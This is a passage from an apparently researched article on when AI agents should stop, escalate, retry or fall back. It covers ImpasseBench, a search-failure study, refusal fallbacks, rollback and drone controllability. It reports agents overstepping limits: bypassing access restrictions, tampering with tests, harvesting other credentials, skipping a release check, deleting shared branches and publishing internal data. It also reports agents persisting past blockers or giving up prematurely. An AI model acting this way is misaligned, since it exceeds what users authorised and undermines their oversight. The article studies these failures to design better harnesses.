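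That comparison is probably too pessimistic about people. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, and the dangerous prompt appeared without warning among routine ones. A user called in after three refusals knows that something unusual has happened. The same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, which suggests that they look closely when a question is rare and seems important. A harness that reaches its limit would therefore do better to show the user the refused actions together and ask how to proceed than to go back to requesting approval for each command.

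## Whether AI agents recognise when to stop

Caps and refusal limits end a run from outside. An agent could often stop sooner, because it reads every error message and search result as it works. But it may carry on after the evidence shows that only outside help can restore progress (over-persistence), or give up before making reasonable checks and recovery attempts (premature handoff). Two experiments from October 2026 examined how agents decide when to stop. One used software repairs that the agent could not finish alone, and the other used a search tool that returned nothing useful.

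### Repair tasks with a blocker

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ImpasseBench from 102 solvable repair tasks in ten Python projects. They put one of twelve blockers into the sandbox, an isolated environment that runs the agent's commands.

| Group | Blockers | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers | Read-only file system, no space to write, unreadable source code, source code the agent may not change, missing software package, sandbox lost early on | Check the permitted ways to recover, then ask for outside help |
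| Verification limits | Unreadable tests, damaged Python environment, sandbox lost after an edit | Save useful changes and report that they are unverified |
| Temporary faults | One failed call to the version-control program Git, two failed calls to the sandbox | Try again and continue |
| Task mismatch | The reported bug is already absent | Check, and report the mismatch |

Agents had 80 steps per run. They could run commands, edit files and declare the task complete. When declaring it complete, they could add that they could not verify the repair, so even a blocked agent could finish honestly.

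For each blocker, the researchers specified what evidence an agent needed to see, and a program marked the step at which it had seen enough. If the agent can't change the source files because they belong to the administrator account, it must have had an edit refused and also have either seen who owns the files or tried and failed to change their permissions. A lost sandbox counts only after three connection errors in a row, because the temporary fault produces the same error twice and then clears. These rules set a point at which asking for help is reasonable, but later attempts were not necessarily useless.

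Chen and colleagues tested eight models with and without an escalation tool, which ends the run and sends a report to a person. They did 19,371 runs in total, including those on unblocked tasks.

### What agents did with the evidence

Under persistent barriers, agents without the escalation tool reached sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, at about step 7.5 on average, and then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of reaching that evidence, and 34.0% used all 80 steps. These figures exclude the few cases in which a run with or without the tool never reached sufficient evidence; with those cases included, 33.5% ran out of steps. The budget was generous, since 98.5% of runs with no blocker or only a temporary fault finished within it.

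The escalation tool made no difference to how soon agents had the evidence, but it changed what they did next. The average number of further calls fell to 17.5, and the share of runs that ran out of steps fell to 6.7%. The models differed widely:

| Model | Calls after the evidence, without the tool | Change with the tool | Runs that hit a limit, without the tool | Runs that hit a limit, with the tool | Runs that ended in escalation |
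|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | −8.9 | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | −6.8 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | −42.4 | 41% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | −30.4 | 49% | 12% | 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | −45.0 | 87% | 14% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | −30.4 | 90% | 26% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | −4.2 | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | −0.9 | 1% | 0% | 20% |

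The models also over-persisted in different ways. When Kimi K2.5 lost the sandbox early on, 79% of its calls after the evidence appeared were exact copies of earlier ones. The share was 6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which made slightly more calls. A harness that checks for identical calls would have caught most of Kimi's loops but few of Haiku's.

The effect of the tool depended on the barrier. When agents could not change the source code, the tool raised the share of runs that ended acceptably from 18% to 73%. When a software package was missing, agents escalated in only two of 264 runs, perhaps because they could try to write a substitute. The tool also made no real difference when the reported bug was already absent. With or without it, only about 11% of runs ended acceptably, such as by the agent reporting the mismatch and leaving the code alone.

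### Unsafe requests

Some blocked agents tried to bypass access restrictions or interfere with the tests they were supposed to pass. The researchers counted these attempts as unsafe requests, even when the sandbox refused them. Under persistent barriers, every unsafe request came after the agent already had sufficient evidence. This timing is only weak evidence that the barrier provoked the requests, because most of a long run comes after step 7.5. Comparison with other tasks provides stronger evidence. Without the escalation tool, 166 runs with a persistent barrier contained an unsafe request, compared with one run under all the other blockers combined and none on unblocked tasks.

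With the tool, the share of runs with an unsafe request after the evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Part of this drop comes from shorter runs, which leave less opportunity for such requests. But calls after the evidence fell by 55%, while runs with an unsafe request fell by 83%, which suggests that shorter runs don't explain the whole drop. They could explain more of it than this comparison suggests if agents tend to make unsafe requests late. In one run the researchers describe, the first unsafe request came 56 steps after the evidence.

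Unsafe requests were concentrated in a few models. Gemini 3.5 Flash made one in 18% of its runs with a persistent barrier and no escalation tool. When the tool was available, 29 cases remained across all models, 24 of them from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither Qwen model made any unsafe requests.

### Giving up on faults that would have cleared

The escalation tool also caused some premature handoffs. When the sandbox failed for two calls and then recovered, agents with the tool escalated without leaving a repair in ten of 816 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of these runs and Kimi for one. In all ten, the first error came from the file editor. In 14 other runs where the first error also came from the editor, the same two models continued and produced a repair. Eight of those repairs passed the tests.

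Agents escalated needlessly in ten of the 816 runs with a brief outage (1.2%), while the tool cut the share of runs that exhausted their steps by 27 percentage points when the barrier was persistent. The balance between these effects depends on how common each fault is. If brief outages were more than about 22 times as common as persistent barriers, needless handoffs would outnumber the exhausted runs the tool prevented. The balance is less favourable for Terra, which escalated in nine of its 102 runs with the brief outage and had never run out of steps without the tool. Terra's gains from the tool were about nine fewer calls per blocked run and a report for the person who has to remove the barrier.

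### A monitor for a model that ignores the tool

Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated in only a fifth of its runs with a persistent barrier. It usually declared the task complete but unverified after about 15 more calls, so it was not especially over-persistent. But when it did not ask for help, nobody would have known to remove the barrier.

Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to the harness and tested it with this model on 102 new tasks. The monitor applies fixed rules to the tool results. If an edit to a file was refused, a listing shows that the administrator owns the file, and an attempt to change its permissions failed, the monitor adds a reminder to the conversation. The reminder prompts the agent to review what it can still do and includes a report form already filled in with the errors and attempted commands. The agent can still continue. If it escalates, a script removes the barrier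 and the agent resumes with its remaining steps.

With the monitor, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs, and successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. No run succeeded until the script removed the barrier. About half of the runs that got this help ended in a repair, both without the monitor (39 of 83) and with it (111 of 217), so the gain came almost entirely from agents asking for help more often. A real operator would take longer than a script, and more requests could create the kind of queue that held up Waymo's cars.

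The monitor was most effective when the agent could not change the source code. In that case, escalations rose from 4 to 79 out of 102. It gave no reminders when the connection to the sandbox was lost, because repeated errors alone are not enough to tell a lasting outage from a temporary one.

On 149 unblocked tasks, the model solved 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The researchers had required the results to rule out a loss of more than 3 percentage points, but the results were consistent with a loss of up to 10.7 points. Because the monitor never issued a reminder on these tasks, the small difference is probably due to chance.

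### What the next person learns

An escalation is useful only if the recipient can act on it. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 reports from runs with persistent barriers, without telling it which model had written each one. It rated 74.1% as containing enough information to begin work and 25.9% as needing an important clarification.

In more than 99% of reports, the agents fully specified the problem that stopped them, the help they needed and the condition for resuming work. But in 35.7%, they gave an incomplete account of their own progress, such as what they had already changed and whether they had tested it. The next person would then have to read through the run to find out, or risk repeating work. A report form with separate fields for saved changes, remaining work and test results could be an easy fix.

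Models that escalated often did not always write good reports. Kimi escalated in 82% of its runs, but only 53% of its reports were sufficient, whereas Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely escalated and 87% of its reports were sufficient. Across all eight models, 54% of runs with a persistent barrier ended in a sufficient report. This figure depends on an AI judge, Terra, whose ratings nobody has compared with those of human readers. Terra rated its own reports highest. It was not told which reports were its own, but its ratings may still be biased towards its own writing style.

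### Useless search results

A failing search tool is harder to recognise than a refused edit, because it still returns text. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop relying on such a tool. Each agent had to answer a factual question in at most eight actions, including the answer. The search covered ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. When the researchers made the search fail, it returned paragraphs from other questions. In some versions it failed throughout, and in others it recovered after one, two or three bad results, so stopping at the first bad result was not always right. Stopping meant giving the best available answer, from memory if necessary.

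After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether the result was useful. They asked in a copy of the conversation, which they then discarded, so the question did not affect the run. Every agent whose judgements they recorded called the failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions after judging five results in a row useless. On the rest, they mostly searched until they ran out of actions.

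In many of those searches, the agent could have given a correct answer but didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, and it answered only one of those questions without being made to. When the researchers made it answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114.

### Comparing decisions at the same step

It is difficult to tell whether an agent stops because of the evidence or because time has passed. If a source fails from the start, a longer run of useless results also means a later step. An agent that always answers at its sixth action would seem to respond to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare different histories at the same step. After five results, for example, an agent may have judged all five useless, or it may have judged the second useful and the others useless. The time-matched contrast is

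share that answer when every result was useless − share that answer when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful

If agents answer in 30% of cases when every result was useless and in 10% when an earlier one was useful, the contrast is +0.20. An agent that decides when to answer based only on elapsed time or the deadline answers equally often in both cases, so its contrast is zero. The researchers combine comparisons made after three, four, five and six results, and leave out the final action.

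| What the agent gets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| The budget, with a countdown | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| A stopping rule in words | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
| A stopping rule that the harness enforces | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

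A negative contrast may be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful may be right to answer. A separate calculation allowed for this. In the three smaller models with basic instructions, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points. With the enforced rule, each one raised it by 15 to 17 points.

### Deadlines and an enforced rule

Telling the agents their budget made them answer, but mostly at the last moment. When the budget doubled from 8 to 16 actions, the three smaller models typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. On a source that never recovered, Llama-3.1-8B made 14.4 calls instead of 7.0 and gave no more correct answers.

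Under the enforced rule, the harness removes the search tools after five consecutive results that the agent has judged useless, leaving only the option to answer. A useful result resets the count, as CUSUM resets its sum. The rule's positive contrast follows from its design, and it stays well below 1 because the comparison includes decisions after three and four results, when the rule does not yet apply. Two other findings are more informative than the contrast. Doubling the budget did not move the stopping point, and success across all versions of the search tool rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5.

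Some of this gain came simply from making agents answer. When the researchers replaced the agent's "useless" judgements with equally frequent signals at random moments, the rule did only 1.1 to 2.9 points worse. Qwen2.5-7B did better when told its budget than under the enforced rule, with 32.8% correct answers against 23.7%. Waiting until the last action does little harm if calls are free and the deadline is known. The enforced rule is more valuable when calls cost money or the budget is large.

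The rule can also make an agent stop too early. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of five for sources that recovered after at most three failures. When they changed the source to recover after five failures, the rule made agents answer just before the search started working again, and Qwen3-8B's success fell from 41% to 20%. A developer would need to know how long a tool's outages usually last before choosing the threshold.

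The rule need not add much computation. For three of the four models in the table, a keyword search of the agent's written reasoning could replace the extra question after each result, changing the success rate by no more than one percentage point. The search did not work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote down a judgement.

The main results held on 300 new questions. Claude Sonnet 5, the only agent that partly followed the evidence without help, still searched until its budget ran out on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on only 100 questions, and most of their detailed comparisons use the four open models, two of which date from 2024. The results are therefore stronger evidence about small models than about the best current ones.

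### Why agents carry on

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks, and see the same tendency in incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The explanation is plausible, because an agent rewarded only for a working repair has no reason to give up. But neither experiment varied the training, so neither tests the explanation directly. Both GPT-5.6 models always ended their blocked runs themselves, although their developer presumably also rewards finished tasks. If training is the cause, its effect must depend heavily on exactly what it rewards.

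Agents may also carry on because they lack an accepted way to stop. The large effect of the escalation tool supports this explanation, but agents without the tool could already end a run by declaring the repair unverified, and many did not. The tool also came with instructions to use it for persistent problems, so the experiment does not show which of the two made the difference. In the search experiment, permission to answer from memory hardly changed the behaviour of two of the small models. It made Qwen3-8B answer early regardless of the evidence, often before a source that was about to recover had returned anything useful.

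Zhang and colleagues argue that agents fail to turn their accumulated judgements into a decision to stop. Poor judgement and poor counting are both unlikely causes, because the agents judged individual results correctly and showing them the running count did not make them stop. Mistaken optimism does not explain the failure either, since Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

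The monitor for Qwen3-Coder 30B more than doubled escalations with a reminder that didn't force the agent to act, which seems to conflict with this pattern. But the reminder appeared only once the evidence was strong, and it came with a partly completed report. This left the agent much less to decide than a running count does, because with a count the agent must judge what number is high enough. In both experiments, agents acted on the evidence more reliably when the harness applied more of the stopping criterion.

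This works best when a developer can specify the evidence in advance. The researchers injected every fault themselves, so they knew which error messages to expect. In real projects, a refused command may have several causes, and a search may return a mixture of stale and correct pages. When Zhang and colleagues used unhelpful paragraphs on the right topic, agents still called 84–97% of them useless, but a harness that acts on such judgements will also act on the wrong ones.

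### How often deployed agents stop to ask

The agents in both experiments worked without a person watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API, where people could intervene. In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic distinguishes this use from tests without human interaction, because in practice Claude pauses for feedback and users interrupt it.

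Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones, according to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a vendor's summary of a study. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Both findings suggest that the agent responds to difficulty.

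The reasons for these pauses mostly differ from those in ImpasseBench. Darwin AI reports that the agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, asked for diagnostic information in 21%, and asked about a vague request in 13%. An agent can be good at asking what the user wants and still fail to recognise that it cannot continue. The figures also count only the pauses that happened, so they do not measure how often the agent carried on when it should have stopped.

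People's interruptions give a rough indication of whether AI agents recognise when to stop. According to Darwin AI, the agent seemed stuck or slow in 17% of interruptions, while the user supplied missing technical context in 32%. According to jc-aiwiki, interventions among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the most challenging tasks doubled. Better performance would explain both changes, but people who trust an agent may also watch it less closely and miss some runs in which it is stuck.

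## Retries, backup tools and second models for AI agents

When a tool or model fails, an agent can often continue by retrying, using another tool or passing the work to another model. Which of these helps depends on why the call failed and whether the first attempt has already had an effect.

### Retries and growing delays

A transient fault, such as a dropped connection or an overloaded server, clears by itself, so a retry often succeeds. A persistent fault, such as a deleted file or a wrong password, makes every retry fail too. One error message may not reveal which kind it is, but each failed retry makes a persistent fault more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of faults are persistent and that each retry has a 50% chance of getting past a transient one. After k failed retries, the probability that the fault is persistent is

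0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵏ)

This gives 47% after three failed retries and 78% after five.

The calculation assumes that retries fail independently. Retries made within the same second do not, because they all reach the same overloaded server. Programs therefore usually wait between attempts and double the delay each time, a method called exponential backoff. If the first delay is 1 second, ten retries cover about 17 minutes, compared with 10 seconds at fixed one-second intervals. Many programs also add a random amount to each delay so that clients that failed at the same moment don't all retry together. According to Anthropic, Claude Code retries transient failures, such as timeouts and overloaded responses, up to ten times with exponential backoff before it shows an error.

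Retries multiply when several layers make them. Suppose a tool's network library tries each request three times, the harness runs each tool call three times, and the model makes the call three times. If the server stays down, one intended request becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the server failed because it was overloaded, the extra requests may keep it from recovering. A developer can let only one layer retry while the others pass the error upwards, or set a shared retry limit for the whole task.

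### Actions that are not safe to repeat

Suppose an agent orders a payment of 500 euros and the bank makes it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets the same timeout it would get if the order had never reached the bank, and if it tries again, it pays twice.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Reading a page or setting a value to 5 is idempotent, but adding 5 to a value, sending an email or making a payment is not. Payment services can make a retry safe with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each order. When a second order arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of paying again.

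This works only if the retry reuses the key. A harness that resends a stored request reuses it, but a model that writes a new tool call after an error may create a new key, and the service will then treat the retry as a new payment. A safer design has the harness derive the key from something fixed, such as the invoice number. If the service does not support keys, the agent needs to check whether the payment went through before trying again.

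### Switching to a backup search

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents switch to a working tool when their usual one fails. They repeated their search experiment but added a backup tool that searched an intact copy of the same paragraphs. The prompt described the backup as slower and more expensive, and recommended it when the main search returned nothing useful. Agents again had eight actions per question.

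| Model | Switched by the fourth action | Correct, main search working | Correct, main search failing | Correct, main search failing and then disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 50% | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 59% | 37% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 68% | 60% | 60% |

The two Qwen3 models typically switched after the first useless result. Qwen3-8B is about as large as Llama-3.1-8B, so size alone does not explain the difference. No model became noticeably more likely to leave the main search as useless results accumulated (the time-matched contrast was at most +0.02).

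The last column shows results when the harness disabled the main search after the agent judged five results in a row useless. With this rule, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were more likely to leave the main search if they had found nothing useful earlier, with contrasts of +0.26 and +0.30. Qwen2.5-7B was still more likely to leave if it had found something useful. Qwen3-32B had almost always switched before the rule could apply.

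The rule also takes effect late. After five useless searches, the agent has three of its eight actions left, enough for only two backup searches and an answer, when each question depends on two paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of five for giving up on searching altogether. Switching to a backup needlessly does much less harm than giving up, so a developer could probably set a lower threshold here.

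Telling agents their budget can make them skip the backup. When the prompt stated the budget, Qwen3-8B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 31% of questions, down from 73%, and it never tried the backup on 44%. The backup in this experiment never failed, but a real one that uses the same outdated index as the main search would return the same bad results.

### A second model after an outage or a refusal

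An agent's model can also become unavailable or decline a request, and providers handle these cases separately. Claude Code has a setting called fallbackModel for an overloaded or unavailable model, as Classmethod's *I investigated the fallback model settings (fallbackModel) in Claude Code* explains. Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models, has a different setting for requests that a safety classifier declines. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (2026) describes its default mode:

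1. The classifier declines the request and usually gives a category, such as cybersecurity.
2. The API looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for that category and sends it the same request.
3. The user receives that model's answer, labelled with its name.
4. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the second model.

If Anthropic recommends no model for the category, or the second model is overloaded, the refusal stands. An outage of the first model does not trigger this fallback, so developers who want to cover both refusals and outages have to set up a separate mechanism for each.

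When a request to Claude Opus 5.5 is flagged, the fallback model depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and requests about biology or the development of frontier language models go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are not sent to another model.

Benchmark scores for Claude models can include a fallback, in which a second model takes over tasks the first refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* labels Fable 5.1 "Default Fallback", and a listing of Opus 5.5 "with fallback" presumably means the same. Such a score measures the models' combined performance. When Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, about 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. If, for illustration, the first model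 solved 60% of the other tasks and the second solved 40% of those it took over, the combined score would be 58.4%, compared with 55.2% if every refusal counted as a failure.

In Anthropic's apps and in Claude Code, the switch is on by default. If a user turns it off, the conversation pauses until the user edits the message or chooses another model. On the API, the refusal stands unless the developer has set up a fallback.

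The classifiers also check files and web pages that the model reads, so opening a document can switch an agent to the less capable model. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. The apps show a notice, but a developer using the API has to check which model answered. The API returns a refusal as a normal response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it.

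### Whether a second model fails independently

A second model reduces outages most if it runs on different infrastructure. Two models from one provider may fail at the same time, and a surge of requests after the first one fails can overload the second, much as a blackout overwhelmed the staff who help robotaxis. Anthropic warns developers that a fallback will still end in a refusal if the second model's usage limits are too low for the extra requests.

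If the first model gives a wrong answer, a second one helps only if it does not make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
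|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but choosing models from different companies did not make their errors independent. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their developers and designs differed. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

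These figures matter most for a harness that compares two models' answers to detect errors. Suppose both models are wrong on the same 5% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the comparison misses an error on 3% of all questions, compared with 1.7% if they chose among the wrong answers at random. A model that judges another's work has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A harness that relies on such a judge may never start the fallback.

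The study does not report how often a second model fails on tasks that the first one failed, which a developer needs to know before handing over a failed task. Suppose each model fails on 10% of tasks. If the failures are independent, both models fail on 1% of tasks, but if the second fails on half of the tasks that the first one failed, both fail on 5%.

Knight and Leveson, and later Ron and colleagues, found that separate programs shared some failures, so the second case is more realistic than independence, although the amount of overlap will depend on the models and the task. Kim and colleagues tested models on exam questions rather than agent tasks, and newer models have since replaced most of those they studied. A developer can measure the overlap by running both models on the same sample of past tasks.

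### Checkpoints, rollback and compensating actions

A fallback that takes over halfway through a task inherits whatever the first attempt has done. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* made an exception for requests during which tools such as code execution had already run on Anthropic's servers. The API returned the refusal for these requests instead of trying another model.

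The simplest way to undo a half-finished attempt is to roll back to a checkpoint, a copy of the state saved before the risky step. Version control already gives software developers checkpoints by storing earlier versions of their files. Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without asking the classifier, and Anthropic notes that people can review these edits through version control.

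Rollback restores only what the checkpoint contains. If other people have changed a shared database since the checkpoint, rolling the database back also deletes their changes. The undone edits may still appear as finished in the agent's conversation history, so the harness has to add a message about the rollback for the model to read.

For effects that the checkpoint doesn't cover, an agent can only take a compensating action, a new step that offsets an earlier one. Suppose it books a flight and then a hotel, and then finds that the conference is full. It cancels the bookings in reverse order, hotel first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Cancellations can cost money, and they can fail, so they also need to be safe to retry.

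| Action | How to reverse or offset it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a project file | Restore the earlier version | Effects of any program that ran with the edit |
| Making a payment | Request a refund | Fees, or a recipient who refuses |
| Deleting a shared branch of code | Restore it from someone's copy | Permanent loss if no copy exists |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first message |
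| Publishing a password | Replace the password | Anything a stranger did with it before then |

Some of these are real risks for agents. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. When the order of steps is flexible, an agent should do the reversible ones first and check their results before taking an irreversible one. In the example, the agent should have checked that the conference had a free place before booking anything.

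### Faults and refusals

The same log records an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another case, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent repeated it with an option that skipped the check. Both agents fell back on a second method when the first failed. But a token found in a file may belong to a different task, and the check existed to stop faulty releases.

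An agent can use a fallback to work around a fault, but not to get around a refusal. When a server is down, nobody has decided against the agent's request, so the agent can switch to another server it is allowed to use without exceeding its authority. But if a person has refused the action or a rule forbids it, getting the same result another way overrides that decision and exceeds what the user authorised. The agent therefore has to find out why it was blocked before it tries another path. This matters most when retrying no longer helps, as with the persistent barriers in ImpasseBench.

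Anthropic's fallback lets a second model answer a request that a classifier has declined. This does not break the rule, because Anthropic set both the restriction and the permitted alternative. It matches each model's safeguards to its capabilities, so it may allow a less capable model to answer a request that it blocks on a stronger one. An agent that sent the declined request to a model of its own choosing would not have that permission.

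An agent needs authorisation for a new route even when the first one failed because of an ordinary fault. At Anthropic, an agent tried a public website after an upload failed. Nobody had refused the upload, but permission to store a report internally does not include permission to publish it.

Error messages often don't identify the cause. "Permission denied" can mean that someone set up a folder wrongly or that the agent should stay out of it. Some software already treats such errors differently from outages. According to *Fallback Models*, a documentation page for the agent framework Agno, 401 and 403 errors, which signal missing credentials or permission, do not trigger the framework's general fallback to another model. LiteLLM, a gateway to models from many providers, applies its general fallback to any type of error. That keeps more requests going, but a withdrawn permission can go unnoticed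 if another model answers successfully.

An agent that recognises a refusal can still cause harm if it misjudges what the user has allowed. When Anthropic examined harmful actions that its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, one user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the shared history.

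If the cause remains unclear, the agent can compare the harm of asking with the harm of carrying on. Suppose asking the user a question does 1 unit of harm, and overriding a real refusal does 99 units more than asking would have. By the threshold formula for stopping, with F = 1 and M = 99, the agent should ask when the probability of a refusal exceeds 1%. A harness can avoid many of these questions by labelling each error whose cause it knows as a temporary fault, a lasting fault or a refusal.

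## How stopping and falling back affect controllability

A refusal only works while people can still intervene in a system, and engineers call that ability controllability. They use the same word for two other kinds of control, and a stop can strengthen one kind while destroying another. If an operator cuts the power to a drone's motors in mid-air, the drone obeys completely, but nothing can steer it any more. It therefore helps to specify what is controllable and by whom:

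- Controllability of the process by its actuators is how far motors, rotors or valves can bring a machine into a desired state.
- Controllability of a malfunction by the person present is how likely a driver, pilot or bystander is to avoid harm when something fails.
- Controllability of the system by people who intervene is how well someone outside it can correct it, take it over or stop it.

### What the remaining actuators can do

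Control engineers describe a machine by its state x, a list of n numbers such as positions and speeds, and its inputs u, such as motor forces. Close to a given operating point, many machines approximately follow

rate of change of x = A·x + B·u

The matrix A describes how the machine moves by itself, and B describes how the inputs act on it. The process is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Rudolf Kalman's rank condition tests this by placing several matrices side by side:

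C = [B, A·B, A²·B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹·B]

The process is controllable if C has rank n, which means that n of its columns point in independent directions.

Suppose a cart's state consists of its position and velocity, and its motor sets its acceleration. B is then (0, 1), because the motor changes the velocity directly, and A·B is (1, 0), because the velocity changes the position. These vectors are independent, so the controllability matrix [B, A·B] has rank 2 and the motor can bring the cart to any position and velocity. Cutting the power sets B to zero, which reduces the rank to 0. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop cuts it after the machine has stopped.

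The rank condition assumes that the inputs can push at least slightly in every direction. Rotors on most drones can only push upwards, so the test can give the wrong answer. *Controllability Analysis for Multirotor Helicopter Rotor Degradation and Failure* (Du, Quan and colleagues, 2014) shows this for a hexacopter, a drone with six rotors. In the standard layout, neighbouring rotors spin in opposite directions so that their twisting effects cancel out. The state has eight numbers: height, roll, pitch, yaw (the heading) and the rate at which each of these changes. If any one rotor fails, C still has rank 8, but the drone is uncontrollable.

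The equations in *Controllability Analysis and Degraded Control for a Class of Hexacopters* (Du, Quan and Cai, 2013) explain why a six-rotor drone can become uncontrollable after losing one rotor. If rotor 2 fails, the drone can hover steadily only if rotor 5, directly opposite, produces no lift. Rotor 5 can then increase its lift but not reduce it. If correcting for a gust requires less lift from rotor 5, no combination of the remaining rotors can produce the correction.

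The 2014 paper therefore adds a second condition. Its control authority index measures how much the rotors can change thrust and torque in every direction, starting from a hover. The drone is controllable only if C has rank 8 and the index is above zero. The researchers calculated the index for the standard layout and for one in which two pairs of neighbouring rotors spin the same way.

| Failed rotor | Index, standard layout | Index, rearranged layout |
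|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 0 |

The rearranged drone remains fully controllable after four of the six possible rotor failures. Changing the spin directions adds no weight, and the only drawback is that the drone has 24% less control authority when healthy, so it can't respond as strongly to gusts.

### Giving up yaw to keep flying

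A drone that loses full control of its motion may still have enough control to land. Du and colleagues' 2013 strategy for a six-rotor drone with one failed rotor stops controlling yaw and uses the remaining rotors only for height, roll and pitch. In a normal hover, each rotor carries 3/18 of the drone's weight. After the failure, the two rotors next to the failed one carry 5/18 each, the opposite rotor carries 2/18 and the other two stay at 3/18. With this division, the drone can control its height and tilt if each rotor can lift more than 5/18 of the drone's weight.

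The researchers' test drone weighed about 15 newtons. To keep it under control after one rotor failed, each rotor had to be able to lift more than 4.2 newtons, and each could lift 6.1. When the researchers switched off one rotor in flight, the drone began to turn about once per second, but the controller kept it level and a person landed it slowly by remote control. In a simulation with weaker rotors, each able to lift only about 27% of the drone's weight, the drone went out of control. Those rotors still had 63% more lift than a normal hover requires, so ordinary flights would not reveal the problem.

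Even a drone with four propellers can keep flying after losing one, as Mueller and D'Andrea showed in experiments in *Stability and control of a quadrocopter*. Their controller gives up control of yaw, an idea they credit to earlier researchers. It lets the drone spin around an axis fixed to its body and controls only where that axis points. Tilting the axis moves the drone sideways.

In one test, the drone was hovering at 2 metres when one propeller stopped. It first used two opposite propellers to build up spin, and the new controller took over after 0.62 seconds. The drone then held its position while spinning more than twice per second, moved 1 metre to the side on command, and landed softly. It also flew with only two opposite propellers, but settled about 2.4 metres from the commanded height because the propellers produced less thrust than expected. Flight with a single propeller worked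 only in a simulation that doubled the propeller's maximum thrust.

A drone with two propellers can control its tilt only if it spins. The propellers can tilt it around only one axis of its body. As the body spins, this axis points in every horizontal direction at some point, so the drone can correct any tilt by pushing at the right moment. Without spin, the controllability matrix for the drone's tilt loses rank.

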